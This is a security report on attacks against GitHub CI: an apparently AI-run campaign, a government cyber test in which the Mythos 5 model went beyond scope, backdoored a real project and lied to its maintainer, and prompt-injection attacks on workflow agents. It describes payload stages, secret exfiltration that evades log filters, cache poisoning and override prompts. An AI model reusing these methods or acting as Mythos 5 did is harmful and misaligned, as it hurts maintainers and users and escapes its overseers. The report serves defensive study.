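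The pace of the attacks does not show whether a person or an agent carried them out. One person could easily open 16 pull requests in four days, and could also make a second attempt after 18 minutes or use a stolen token after 19. Six attempts at awesome-go in 18 hours is rather slow for an agent. That pace would fit a person who came back to the keyboard now and then, or an agent that somebody started several times a day. The separate sessions in the account's own log make the second explanation more likely.

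The variety of the attacks is better evidence that an agent carried them out, since each attack suited the workflow it targeted. In one issue at datadog-agent, the attacker told the project's AI to ignore a specific warning in the AI's instructions, but also tried to add a code owner who did not exist. Language models often read closely and still make this kind of mistake, although people in a hurry do too.

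A person almost certainly did some of the work, such as setting up the cryptocurrency wallets and deciding to start the campaign. The Trivy takeover also seems out of character, because the attacker had left only a harmless commit at Datadog, while somebody deleted years of releases at Trivy. The evidence connects hackerbot-claw to the theft of the token and to the defaced front page, but it connects the later destruction only to the token. A person may have taken over after the theft of such a powerful token, or the agent may have gone on to use everything the token allowed.

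Hamsen and colleagues hedge in places, as when they write "the attacker (or the AI model embodying it)". An AI agent probably ran this attack, because a model choosing and carrying out the steps explains the variety better than a script or one very busy person would. It's much less certain that the agent worked unsupervised. Neither Sharma nor Hamsen and colleagues name an operator.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the British government test

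In the second case, unlike the first, it is clear who chose the steps, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, ran the agent on its own systems and kept the transcripts. Anthropic sells the model, Mythos 5, for cybersecurity work and does not offer it to the general public, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

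Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI set Mythos 5 a hacking challenge of the kind known as "capture the flag". To solve it, the model had to get into a simulated network and find some protected data, called the flag. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as was usual in its cyber tests at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

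Nobody had asked the model to attack an outside project, but AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the instructions did not forbid using the internet in this way or manipulating people. AISI had not previously thought such prohibitions necessary for models with safety training.

The most serious attack began after the model had failed to reach the flag. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the instructions had mistakenly prohibited the intended route, which made the challenge very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to solve within the rules. The model then detected that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and searched the site for software that the machine might be downloading.

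One repository's name matched a word from the theme of the exercise. This led the model to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the test network's records. The model planned to put a backdoor into software that one of the two developers maintained, wait for the test machine to install the update, and then take control of the machine. But neither developer had anything to do with AISI or the test, so the plan could not have worked even if the maintainer had accepted the code.

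The faulty instructions only partly explain why agents went outside the test. According to AISI, agents also did so in some runs where they had the information needed to solve the challenge properly.

If the maintainer had merged the pull request, it would have compromised anyone working on the code. The project's release workflow would then have built the backdoor into the installers that ordinary users download. To get the pull request approved, the model concealed what its code did and used invented identities to vouch for it. It continued for 34 hours and produced three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after somebody exposed it.

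A member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. The malware briefly gave the agent access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). This person posted a public warning, and The Hacker News reports that the maintainer closed the pull request despite the model's denials.

AISI discovered the attack separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff looked through the agent's activity, found the pull request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, the agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch them as they worked, and only its general security checks caught the traffic. It found no evidence that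 anyone had been harmed, and it worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

The attack occurred during a larger set of tests, with 122 runs across seven models. AISI counted 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single chain of events. The Hacker News warns against using the totals to compare the two models, because AISI has not shown that it tested them under the same conditions.

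One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. A defender who blocks one agent may therefore face another that starts with the first one's accounts.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this failure from three incidents that Anthropic had reported on 30 July, in which Claude models reached the internet because of a mistake in another organisation's test environment. AISI had given its agents internet access intentionally, so Willison was not surprised that agents with their safety filters off and an open connection had started attacking real targets.

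### Whether the model mistook real people for part of the test

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, the incident is weak evidence of how the model would behave when it knew its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran tests for AISI to see whether the model had made this mistake.

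A model can process only so much text at once, so a long-running agent periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet so that it could not harm anyone.

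With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet after only about four, it was already more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The researchers also tried adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in three of 25 samples.

An honest mistake therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it carry on with the task. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training that favours completing tasks caused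 this reasoning, but describe their evidence as indirect.

They also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four models each did so in 1 per cent or less.

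The low figures are hard to interpret. They include the results for Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Constantin reports that Anthropic saw a similar improvement in its own replays. But these models also suspected more often that someone was testing whether they would behave as intended, and may have held back for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's figure may overstate how readily it would attack on the real internet, because in 89 per cent of samples the model stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

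These percentages measure how often a model attempts an attack that nobody asked for. Criminals can ask for an attack, so what stops it from working matters more to them. The models' reasons for holding back are useful here. Opus 5 and several others mostly gave up because they judged the attack harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, such as failing to open an email or GitHub account. For a model like Mythos 5, checks on new accounts may protect projects more than its safety training does, though in the real incident it eventually got past GitHub's checks.

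### What the agents were able to do

Mythos 5 had to persuade a maintainer to merge its code, and it failed. hackerbot-claw mostly attacked workflows that ran a stranger's code without anyone's approval, and these attacks usually succeeded. They exploited flaws that security researchers had described publicly for years, and neither agent is known to have discovered a new kind of weakness. If the profile was accurate, hackerbot-claw used a model that anyone could pay to use, so an attacker does not need a restricted model to exploit these flaws.

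Mythos 5's attack involved a much wider range of skills. It researched its targets, wrote working malware, hid it behind a real bug fix and responded to criticism for a day and a half. Its judgement was much worse than its technical work, since it spent all this effort on a project that could never have led it to the flag. An attacker using the model could have prevented this mistake by choosing the target.

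One maintainer's refusal is too little evidence to tell how often such an agent would succeed. The person who tested the code knew to isolate it first, and many small projects have nobody who would do that. AISI considers that several of the attempts nearly succeeded. In its view, they failed because people were alert, and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

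## Mass campaigns of malicious pull requests and issues

The hackerbot-claw agent opened six pull requests over 18 hours against awesome-go alone. An attacker can avoid that effort by sending nearly the same pull request to hundreds of projects and accepting that most will fail. Each failure loses the attacker little, because GitHub accounts and pull requests are free. The main drawback is that people soon notice hundreds of similar pull requests and can easily connect them.

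### The prt-scan campaign

On 2 April 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen publicly identified an automated campaign against projects that used the pull_request_target trigger. Researchers call the campaign prt-scan, after the first part of its branch names. An account called ezmtebo opened more than 475 malicious pull requests in 26 hours. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* (2026) traces the campaign back to 11 March, through five earlier accounts.

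| Account | Active in 2026 | Pull requests | Where the attacker put the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| testedbefore | 11–13 March | 10 | Python setup files and Makefiles |
| beforetested-boop | 13–16 March | 47 | JavaScript package files and Makefiles |
| 420tb | 28 March | 11 | Not described |
| 69tf420 | 28–29 March | Not counted | A plain shell script |
| elzotebo | 2 April | 13 | Files chosen to suit the project, or the shell script |
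| ezmtebo | 2–3 April | Over 475 | Mostly files chosen to suit the project |

The accounts were easy to link because their pull requests shared the title "ci: update build configuration" and their six email addresses led to only two mailboxes. The attacker used a Proton Mail feature that lets one user receive mail at many variants of an address, so each new GitHub account took little effort to set up.

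The accounts other than 69tf420 opened at least 556 pull requests. The March waves attracted no public attention, but Eriksen spotted the big wave almost at once. Wiz dates Eriksen's warning to the day ezmtebo was created. If the date is right, the account kept opening pull requests for more than half a day after it was exposed.

To find targets, the attacker searched for repositories whose workflows used pull_request_target. The attacker then forked each one, added code to a file that the project's CI was likely to run, and opened a pull request. Wiz divides the code into five stages:

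1. Print the runner's environment variables and the workflow token in the log, in compressed and encoded form.
2. Use the token to list the names of the project's secrets, and ask the cloud provider for any credentials that belong to the runner's machine.
3. Add a temporary workflow to the project that prints the values of those secrets.
4. Label the attacker's own pull request, in case another workflow is waiting for a maintainer's label.
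5. Keep running in the background for ten minutes, watch for credentials that later steps load, and post them as comments on the pull request.

The encoding in the first stage gets the secrets past GitHub's log filter, so the attacker never needed a server to receive them. SafeDep, a security company, examined the last wave while it was still going on, and its *prt-scan* (2026) notes that all the stolen data left through GitHub's own logs and comments. SafeDep concludes that nobody could detect the theft by watching network traffic, which is a little too strong because the requests for cloud credentials are unusual enough to raise an alarm. This method was also worse for the victims, because anyone who recognised the encoded text in a public log could have decoded it.

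The attacker's progress from crude shell scripts to AI-generated code fitted to each project was less steady than Wiz describes. In the first wave, the attacker already put code into Python setup files and Makefiles, which hold build instructions. In late March, the attacker went back to a plain shell script of about 350 lines. The last account used the widest range of methods, with test files for Go projects, altered build commands for JavaScript projects, and, for Python projects, a file that the testing tool pytest loads automatically. Even so, SafeDep calls the shell script the main variant in that wave.

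The attacker's pace hardly changed either. On 28 March the account 420tb opened 11 pull requests in 37 minutes, or one every 3.4 minutes. Five days later the account ezmtebo opened one every 3.3 minutes for 26 hours.

Wiz also gives a rate of about seven pull requests an hour over more than 22 hours, which does not match its own total. At that rate, the account would have opened only 182 in 26 hours. SafeDep had already found 256 before the wave ended, so the higher rate is much more likely to be right.

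### What the attacker obtained

Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts and found that fewer than 10 per cent succeeded. Most of the successful attempts targeted small hobby projects and exposed only the short-lived credentials of a single workflow run.

SafeDep reports that maintainers merged none of the 256 pull requests it found, but the attacker did not need anyone to merge the code.

SafeDep describes in detail a break-in at a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian. The project's test workflow used `pull_request_target` and fetched the attacker's code from the pull request. The attacker had changed `package.json`, which lists the commands for building and testing the project, so that each command ran the malicious code before doing its normal job. The build passed, with tests covering 99.86 per cent of the code, and nothing about the result would have made a maintainer suspicious. Somebody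 else reading the pull request noticed the change, and the maintainer closed the request.

By then the code had run in a job with access to the workflow token and a personal access token. SafeDep found no stolen data in the pull request's comments. Either the attempt to post it failed, perhaps because the token did not allow commenting, or the attacker took what they needed from the log.

The most serious damage Wiz reports was on npm, the public index from which JavaScript programmers install packages. The attacker compromised 106 versions of two packages. Both packages had the same maintainer, so a single break-in may account for all 106. The version numbers began with 0.0.0 and included a pull request number, like those of the previews that some projects publish automatically for each proposed change. A project that depends on an ordinary release would not normally receive such a version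 in an update. Wiz doesn't say how many people installed a compromised version.

Wiz also confirmed the theft of some longer-lived credentials for Amazon's cloud service AWS and the web hosting companies Cloudflare and Netlify. In one case, the first stage captured only the workflow token, but the background process captured an AWS secret key when a test loaded it minutes later. The process missed the key's matching ID, which AWS also requires, because it did not search for the ID's name.

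### Why most attempts failed

Many of the targets probably had nothing to exploit, because their workflows used pull_request_target only for chores such as adding labels and never ran untrusted code. The attacker searched only for the trigger, which avoided the work of reading each workflow but led to wasted pull requests. Wiz does not say how many attempts failed for this reason, so the failures should not all be credited to good defences.

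Other attempts failed because the code was in the wrong place. The attacker put a Rust build file into a Python project, where nothing would run it. The plain shell script had a similar problem because it needed a command to call it, and under pull_request_target the attacker could not add that command to the workflow file. Neither Wiz nor SafeDep explains what would have called the script.

Even when the attacker's code ran, it was limited because the attacker had misunderstood GitHub's permissions. The third and fourth stages needed a token with write access to the repository, and Wiz found that the targeted workflows usually did not provide one.

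Wiz calls the labelling stage dead code, and has a better argument than SafeDep, which warns that the stage defeats a protection many projects rely on. The stage can add a label only when the attacker's code is already running with permission to add labels, which is most of what the label was supposed to prevent. A label added with the workflow token also does not normally start another workflow, because GitHub has a rule against endless loops.

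Some well-known projects did have defences that worked. Wiz names Sentry, OpenSearch, IPFS, NixOS, Jina AI and recharts, and credits three measures between them:

- approval for first-time contributors
- workflows that run only for certain accounts
- workflows that start only when a change affects certain files

Restricting a workflow to certain accounts is the strongest of these defences, since a newly created account cannot get round it. Running a workflow only when certain files change is much weaker, because an attacker who read the workflow could change one of those files. It probably worked here because the attacker had not read the workflow.

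Wiz gives particular credit to contributor approval, but does not say which projects it protected. The claim is also hard to reconcile with GitHub's approval setting, which does not cover pull_request_target. Perhaps some of these projects tested strangers' code under the ordinary pull_request trigger, where the run did wait for approval. If so, approval made little difference, because the run would have had no secrets to steal.

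Alternatively, some projects may have added an approval step of their own, for example by keeping their secrets in an environment that a named reviewer has to unlock. This would have offered protection against prt-scan, because a reviewer who opened the change would have seen a stranger's 350-line script under a title about build configuration. The campaign is therefore reasonable evidence for having a person review strangers' code before it can access a project's secrets, but poor evidence that GitHub's standard approval setting ensures such a review.

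### Multiplying attempts by the success rate

Less than 10 per cent of prt-scan's 450 attempts succeeded, which means somewhat fewer than 45 break-ins. Wiz reports "dozens of successful compromises" from about 500 attempts. Two dozen would be about 5 per cent, so the success rate was probably between 5 and 10 per cent.

About six of hackerbot-claw's 16 pull requests, or 38 per cent, got its script to run. Each prt-scan attempt was at best about a quarter as likely to work, but there were nearly thirty times as many. To reach 45 break-ins at hackerbot-claw's rate, an attacker would need 120 well-chosen pull requests and would first have to find that many vulnerable projects.

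Volume helps even more if the attacker needs only one success. If N independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 16 attempts give a 15 per cent chance of breaking in somewhere, and 475 attempts give a 99 per cent chance. Defenders would have to reduce the success rate well below 1 per cent to make a campaign of that size likely to fail everywhere.

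Real attempts are not fully independent, which slightly helps defenders. A mistake in a mass-produced payload spoils every attempt that uses it, rather than the single attempt a careful attacker would lose. A single change to the platform can also make hundreds of attempts fail together.

Counting break-ins also treats every project as equally valuable. One stolen token gave an attacker control of Trivy, a tool used by thousands of organisations, and none of prt-scan's dozens of successes was comparable. A better measure of harm would multiply the number of break-ins by the average number of people who depend on each compromised project. Sending more pull requests does little to raise that average if well-known projects are better defended, as they were here. But an attacker who sends enough of them may still find an important project with an insecure workflow, and later campaigns have been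 far larger. In November 2026 attackers used stolen accounts to send the wfx-loot pull requests to 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*.

### A campaign that also used issues and comments

An attempt takes even less effort if the attacker doesn't submit any code. On 29 October 2026 the security company Radware published *Inside a GitHub Supply Chain Attack Campaign*, in which Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly report a coordinated campaign against public repositories. The attackers posted issues and comments as well as pull requests. They used command injection, a broader term that covers the script injection in the earlier issue-title example, and tried to extract data from the projects' CI systems. Babo and Nakibly found evidence that some of the commands ran.

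A stranger needs only an account and some text to attack through an issue. They don't have to create a fork or choose a build file, and they can send the same text to any number of projects. But the attack depends on a narrower weakness, because the project must have a workflow that pastes the particular issue field containing the text into a command. An attacker who doesn't check for this first should expect a very low success rate. Evidence that a command ran also doesn't show that anything was stolen, since the job may have had no secrets and a token that could only read public code.

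Nothing in Radware's description of the campaign suggests the use of a language model. Radware filed the article under threat intelligence rather than in its separate category for AI agents, which is a small hint that it saw the attack as an ordinary one. A script can easily post prepared text to a list of repositories, so "scripted attack" is the best label unless better evidence appears.

### What a language model added

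Wiz thinks the prt-scan attacker used a model because the attacker worked quickly, chose a different approach for each project, and submitted code that followed each project's conventions.

The speed is not evidence of AI use, since 420tb was working at the same pace in March, before the wave that Wiz describes as AI-augmented. Megalodon, an attack about fifty times faster, pushed 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories in six hours on 18 May 2026, according to Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours* (2026), which describes it only as automated.

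Choosing a different file for each project is better evidence that a model was used, but a script can also do much of this. It could check whether a repository contains `package.json` and, if so, add the same malicious code to the start of every command in that file. This is essentially what happened to the Obsidian plugin, so the break-in we know most about did not require a model. SafeDep sorts the payloads into a few variants and does not suggest that a model wrote them.

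A model probably wrote at least some of the code, and the best evidence is in the code's details. Wiz found Go test files structured as a Go programmer would expect, which are harder to produce from a template across many projects. It also found mistakes typical of a model, such as a file called `pip.py`, named after Python's package installer, that made no sense where the attacker put it.

There is much less evidence that a model was running the campaign. The title of the pull requests never changed, and the requests to GitHub came from a common Python library. The attacker kept the two stages that needed write access through successive waves, although they rarely worked. An agent that read the logs, as hackerbot-claw appears to have done at RustPython, should have noticed the permission errors and tried something else. In this report's terms, prt-scan was an AI-assisted attack in which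 a script sent the pull requests.

The model may have helped mainly by sparing the attacker from having to know several programming languages. A skilled person would have needed weeks to fit code to hundreds of projects by hand, while the last wave did it without slowing down. It is unclear whether this made the attacks more successful, because Wiz does not break down the success rate by wave or by type of payload. If the fitted code did no better than the shell script, the model added little besides variety. The attacker would have gained more by having the model read each workflow before opening a pull request, which prt-scan did not do.

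## Hijacking the AI agents that run inside workflows

A workflow that uses a language model may be open to prompt injection even if it doesn't run strangers' code (as the prt-scan attack required) or paste their text into a command (as the malicious issue attacks required). An agent that labels issues or reviews pull requests has to read what strangers write, so an attacker can include instructions in that text and hope the model follows them.

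### How an issue turns into an action

In a typical labelling workflow, the maintainer writes the model's instructions at the start of the prompt, and GitHub inserts the new issue's title and body below them. The model receives all of this as one piece of text. Headings and warnings can suggest which part is only data, but nothing forces the model to treat it that way. Putting the issue in an environment variable stops script injection but not prompt injection, because the model still reads the issue's text.

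An agent also has tools, and it usually runs in a job that holds a workflow token and an API key for the model provider. Even a model without tools can do damage if a later step uses its answer in a command.

Wang and colleagues separate these two routes. In a prompt-to-agent attack, a stranger's text reaches an agent that has tools, and the agent does the harm itself. In a prompt-to-script attack, the text influences the model's answer, and an ordinary script later acts on that answer. Their main example contains both. It comes from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which used Codex to label its own issues:

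1. Anyone could start the workflow by opening an issue, because its list of permitted users contained only a wildcard.
2. The first job put the issue's title and body into a prompt and asked Codex for suitable labels.
3. That job passed Codex's final message to a second job.
4. A script in the second job read the labels from the message and applied them to the issue.

An attacker could use the issue to make Codex misuse its tools in step 2 (prompt-to-agent) or to control the message that the script trusts in step 4 (prompt-to-script). The prompt-to-script attack could do little harm in this case because the script handled each label as a quoted value. An attacker could choose the labels but not add a command.

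The same pattern was much more dangerous in a template that GitHub offered for summarising new issues. The workflow had a model write a one-paragraph summary and pasted it between single quotation marks in a shell command. An apostrophe in the summary would close the quotation and allow script injection. Even a harmless summary containing "doesn't" would have broken the command. An attacker only had to get the model to repeat some text from the issue, as a summary might naturally do.

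GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 with an environment variable. Projects that had already copied the template did not receive the fix, and Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still used the old version.

Google's example workflow for sorting issues with Gemini checked that the model had chosen valid labels, but not that the issue numbers in its answer belonged to the issues it had been given. Text in one issue could therefore change the labels on another. More than 100 workflows had adopted this example or a close variant before Google corrected it.

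### PromptPwnd

In December 2025 the security company Aikido warned that many workflows combined text from strangers, powerful tools and valuable credentials. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* demonstrates the problem on the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, where a workflow used Gemini to sort issues.

The agent could run only four commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on an issue. It also held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a workflow token that could change issues and pull requests. Daelman submitted an issue about a broken login button, with a passage below it disguised as additional project instructions. The model followed the passage and replaced the issue's text with two of the credentials. This edit leaked them because anyone can read an issue on a public project.

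Daelman calls this the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise CI. That overstates the result somewhat, because Aikido ran the test on a private copy with test credentials. The test showed that the workflow was vulnerable, but not that an attacker had exploited it. Google fixed the flaw within four days. Daelman also reports the pattern at five or more unnamed Fortune 500 companies, and Aikido sells a scanner that looks for it.

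Daelman explains that the standard actions for Claude Code and Codex normally run only when the person who triggers them has write access to the repository. A maintainer can remove this check with a wildcard, as OpenAI did in its labelling workflow. Codex also removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner by default. Once the wildcard was in place for the Claude Code action, Aikido could almost always steal a privileged workflow token, even when the workflow kept a stranger's text out of the prompt and left Claude to fetch it with a tool.

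### The Cline compromise

Cline, an AI coding assistant, had reached five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a workflow in which Claude Opus 4.5 sorted new issues. They used the wildcard, put each issue's title directly into the prompt and gave Claude shell access.

adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, describes testing an attack on a copy of the repository. The title posed as a tool error and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package ran a script of its own during installation, so Claude never saw the harmful commands. Claude installed it in every test.

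The developers had restricted the workflow's token so that it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. The only other credential directly within reach was the key for Anthropic's service. But the workflow shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. By poisoning the cache, an attacker could run code in that job and steal its publishing tokens.

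Those tokens could also publish ordinary releases. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, so a token for the nightly extension also worked for the main one. On npm, the nightly and stable versions of Cline's command-line program belonged to the same package.

adnanthekhan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, by email and by a direct message to its chief executive. The only response was an automatic ticket number. On 9 February adnanthekhan published the details, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

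Somebody else had exploited the flaw before it was disclosed, although the unauthorised release appeared eight days after the disclosure. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. Its title closely resembled the ones adnanthekhan had used in testing. The account that opened it was called glthub-actions, with an "l" where GitHub has an "i". The account closed the issue within about five minutes and changed the title to "user error".

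The attacker probably learned the method from adnanthekhan's tests in a public copy of Cline's repository, where anyone could read the test issues from 2 January onwards. Three days after the attacker opened their issue, Cline's nightly builds began to fail in a way typical of a cache-poisoning tool adnanthekhan had released. The failures are consistent with the tokens being stolen at about that time, although nobody has published a log of the theft.

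Cline then tried and failed to shut the attacker out. Its *Post-mortem* explains that staff replaced the marketplace tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. They checked their work on an npm management page that did not show the exposed token. On 10 February an anonymous person told adnanthekhan that they had working credentials. adnanthekhan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every token.

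On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. It was identical to the previous release except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. StepSecurity estimated that the altered version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in that period, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

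The altered package was available for eight hours, which Cline describes as a small exposure window. But the attacker had posted the issue 20 days earlier, and the vulnerable workflow had been open to anyone for 50 days when Cline removed it. A more harmful package could have stolen passwords from thousands of programmers' computers.

Bargury is confident that the attacker was a bug hunter, not a criminal, because the package did no damage and the same account had tested a repository that New Relic, a monitoring company, had set up for bug hunters. That may be right, but bug hunters normally report what they find, and installing software on strangers' computers goes well beyond a demonstration. There is no evidence that a model ran the attack, which required only a title that someone else had already shown to work.

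### Comment and Control

Cline's maintainers had removed a default protection. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, who worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed attacks on three agents that large companies had worked hard to secure. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* names them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

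The researchers called the method "Comment and Control", after "command and control", the usual term for the channel through which attackers direct malware. Here GitHub can be the channel. The attacker puts instructions in an issue or comment, and the stolen data can come back the same way. In one test, Gemini posted its own API key on a public issue.

The attack on Copilot is the most informative. Guan's account, reposted by ThreatCluster, describes bypassing all three protections that GitHub had added around the model: a filter that removed secrets from the agent's environment, a scan for leaked secrets, and a firewall that restricted network access. A firewall is of limited use against this kind of theft because a coding agent must reach GitHub, and much of GitHub is public.

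All three companies paid Guan's team for the reports. None published a security advisory or a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws), according to The Register, as relayed by Claw Times. Many projects follow the standard advice to pin an action to one exact version, and they get automatic alerts when that version has a known flaw. Without an advisory, they may unknowingly keep a vulnerable version for months.

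*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the name in more detail. One target, months after Aikido's warning, was Google's action for running Gemini CLI. The prompt labelled the stranger's text as untrusted, and the agent could use only certain shell commands, such as ones for reading and searching files. The agent still leaked credentials because its file-reading commands could also read files outside the project. Google acknowledged the flaw and fixed it.

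The same researchers also attacked agents that a stranger can't start. If only a maintainer can start the agent, an attacker can hide instructions in a comment and wait for a maintainer to ask the agent about the issue, as in the attack on GitLab Duo. The attacker can also post something harmless and change it after the maintainer has looked at it, as adnanthekhan did with Copilot. Restricting who can start the agent therefore makes an attack slower and less certain, but doesn't prevent it.

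### The attempts on ambient-code and Datadog

The hackerbot-claw account tried prompt injection against two projects, and Claude refused each time.

The ambient-code/platform project had Claude Code review every pull request. Anyone could start the workflow, which used `pull_request_target`, fetched code from strangers' forks, and had a token that could write to the repository. The workflow also had Claude read CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the model. Because the workflow had fetched the fork, Claude read the attacker's version of this file. The file is a better place for an attacker's instructions than the body of an issue, because the workflow had Claude treat it as trusted.

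In the first pull request, the attacker replaced 109 lines of project documentation with instructions to add a message to the project's front page, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, posted a warning instead. The second pull request disguised similar instructions as a review policy, and Claude refused those too. Sharma reports that the second review took 89 seconds and 14 tool calls and cost $0.39. That is cheap for a security review, but an attacker could spend almost nothing to send a thousand such pull requests, which would cost the project $390.

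Sharma argues that the attack would have failed even if Claude had obeyed, because the workflow allowed it to run only four shell commands, which were for viewing a pull request, viewing its changes, commenting on it and listing issues. Claude could not have edited the front page or committed anything, even though the workflow's token had permission to do so.

They would not have prevented the false approval, because Claude was allowed to comment. A maintainer who relied on the reviewer might then have merged the change, and later Claude sessions would have loaded the attacker's instructions from the project. Claude's comments could also have exposed anything sensitive it could read.

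At Datadog, the attacker targeted a workflow in the datadog-agent repository that used Claude to assign each new issue to a team. Claude wrote its answer to a file, and the workflow used the answer in a Slack message. The attacker opened two issues about 14 minutes apart, and in each tried both routes that Wang and colleagues describe. To make Claude misuse its tools, the attacker told it in one issue to label every open issue and in the other to edit the list of code owners. Both issues also dictated the contents of the answer file, including a story about hackerbot-claw that was meant to appear in Datadog's Slack.

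Claude recognised both attempts. Hamsen and colleagues add that a successful attack could not have reached sensitive secrets, created pull requests or put code in the repository. It might still have produced a false message from a trusted bot, which a more serious attacker could use to deceive staff.

These four refusals are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about how often such attacks work. If each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, four failures in a row would happen about 6 per cent of the time. The attempts were also crude. The text at Datadog openly told Claude to ignore its previous instructions, while the title that worked on Opus 4.5 in the Cline tests looked like a routine technical problem.

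### How often a model gives in

Developers measure resistance to prompt injection and publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Hamsen and colleagues quote the following figures for three Anthropic models:

| Model | Attempts allowed | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 58.4% |

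The Haiku figure is for far fewer attempts, so the table understates how much more vulnerable that model is. If attempts are independent, each one has about a 0.24 per cent chance of success against Opus 4.6, 0.5 per cent against Sonnet 4.5 and 8.4 per cent against Haiku 4.5. On the same assumption, at least one of ten attempts against Opus 4.6 would succeed about 2.4 per cent of the time.

An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than these rates suggest, but repeating the same failed text may never work.

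These percentages can't be assumed to hold for the several newer models Anthropic has since released, including Opus 5.5. The old rates still matter for workflows that name an old model. Cline's workflow specified a date-stamped version of Opus 4.5, and a workflow like that keeps using the same model until someone edits the file or the provider withdraws the model. Small models like Haiku also cost less, which gives projects a reason to use them for simple chores such as labelling.

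The rate also depends on the attack and on the agent's surroundings. Fendley and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and action, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from the Gemini 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. Their program could make up to ten attempts, adapting its approach after each failure, and it succeeded against all nine. On average it needed 1 to 2.3 attempts to get the model to make a harmful tool call, and 2.3 to 6 to achieve the attacker's goal despite the tool restrictions.

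The attacks were far more successful than Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt would suggest. The two tests measured different tasks, so both could be right, but a maintainer shouldn't use the figure in a system card to estimate a determined attacker's chances against a particular workflow. The tests also suggest that restricting an agent's tools helps, since the attacker usually needed several more attempts, but that the restrictions in these workflows had gaps.

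### Two counts of vulnerable workflows

Two teams have measured how common these weaknesses are. Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, which traces a stranger's text through a workflow file without running the workflow. Fendley and colleagues built JAW, which runs a copy of the workflow and tries to hijack the agent.

| | TaintAWI | JAW |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows searched | 13,392 that use a listed AI action | 112,568 from recently active repositories |
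| Who starts the agent | A stranger | A stranger, or a maintainer who is unaware of the attack |
| What counts as a weakness | A stranger's text can steer an agent with tools, or a later command | The agent leaks a secret, misuses protected data or sends a request for the attacker |
| How the team confirmed it | By reading each reported workflow | By a successful attack on a private copy with fake secrets |
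| Workflows found | 496 | 4,174 |

Both results happen to be 3.7 per cent of the workflows searched. TaintAWI's total includes only workflows that use AI actions, while Fendley and colleagues collected workflows from active repositories whether or not they used a model. The share of agents that JAW could hijack must therefore be higher than 3.7 per cent.

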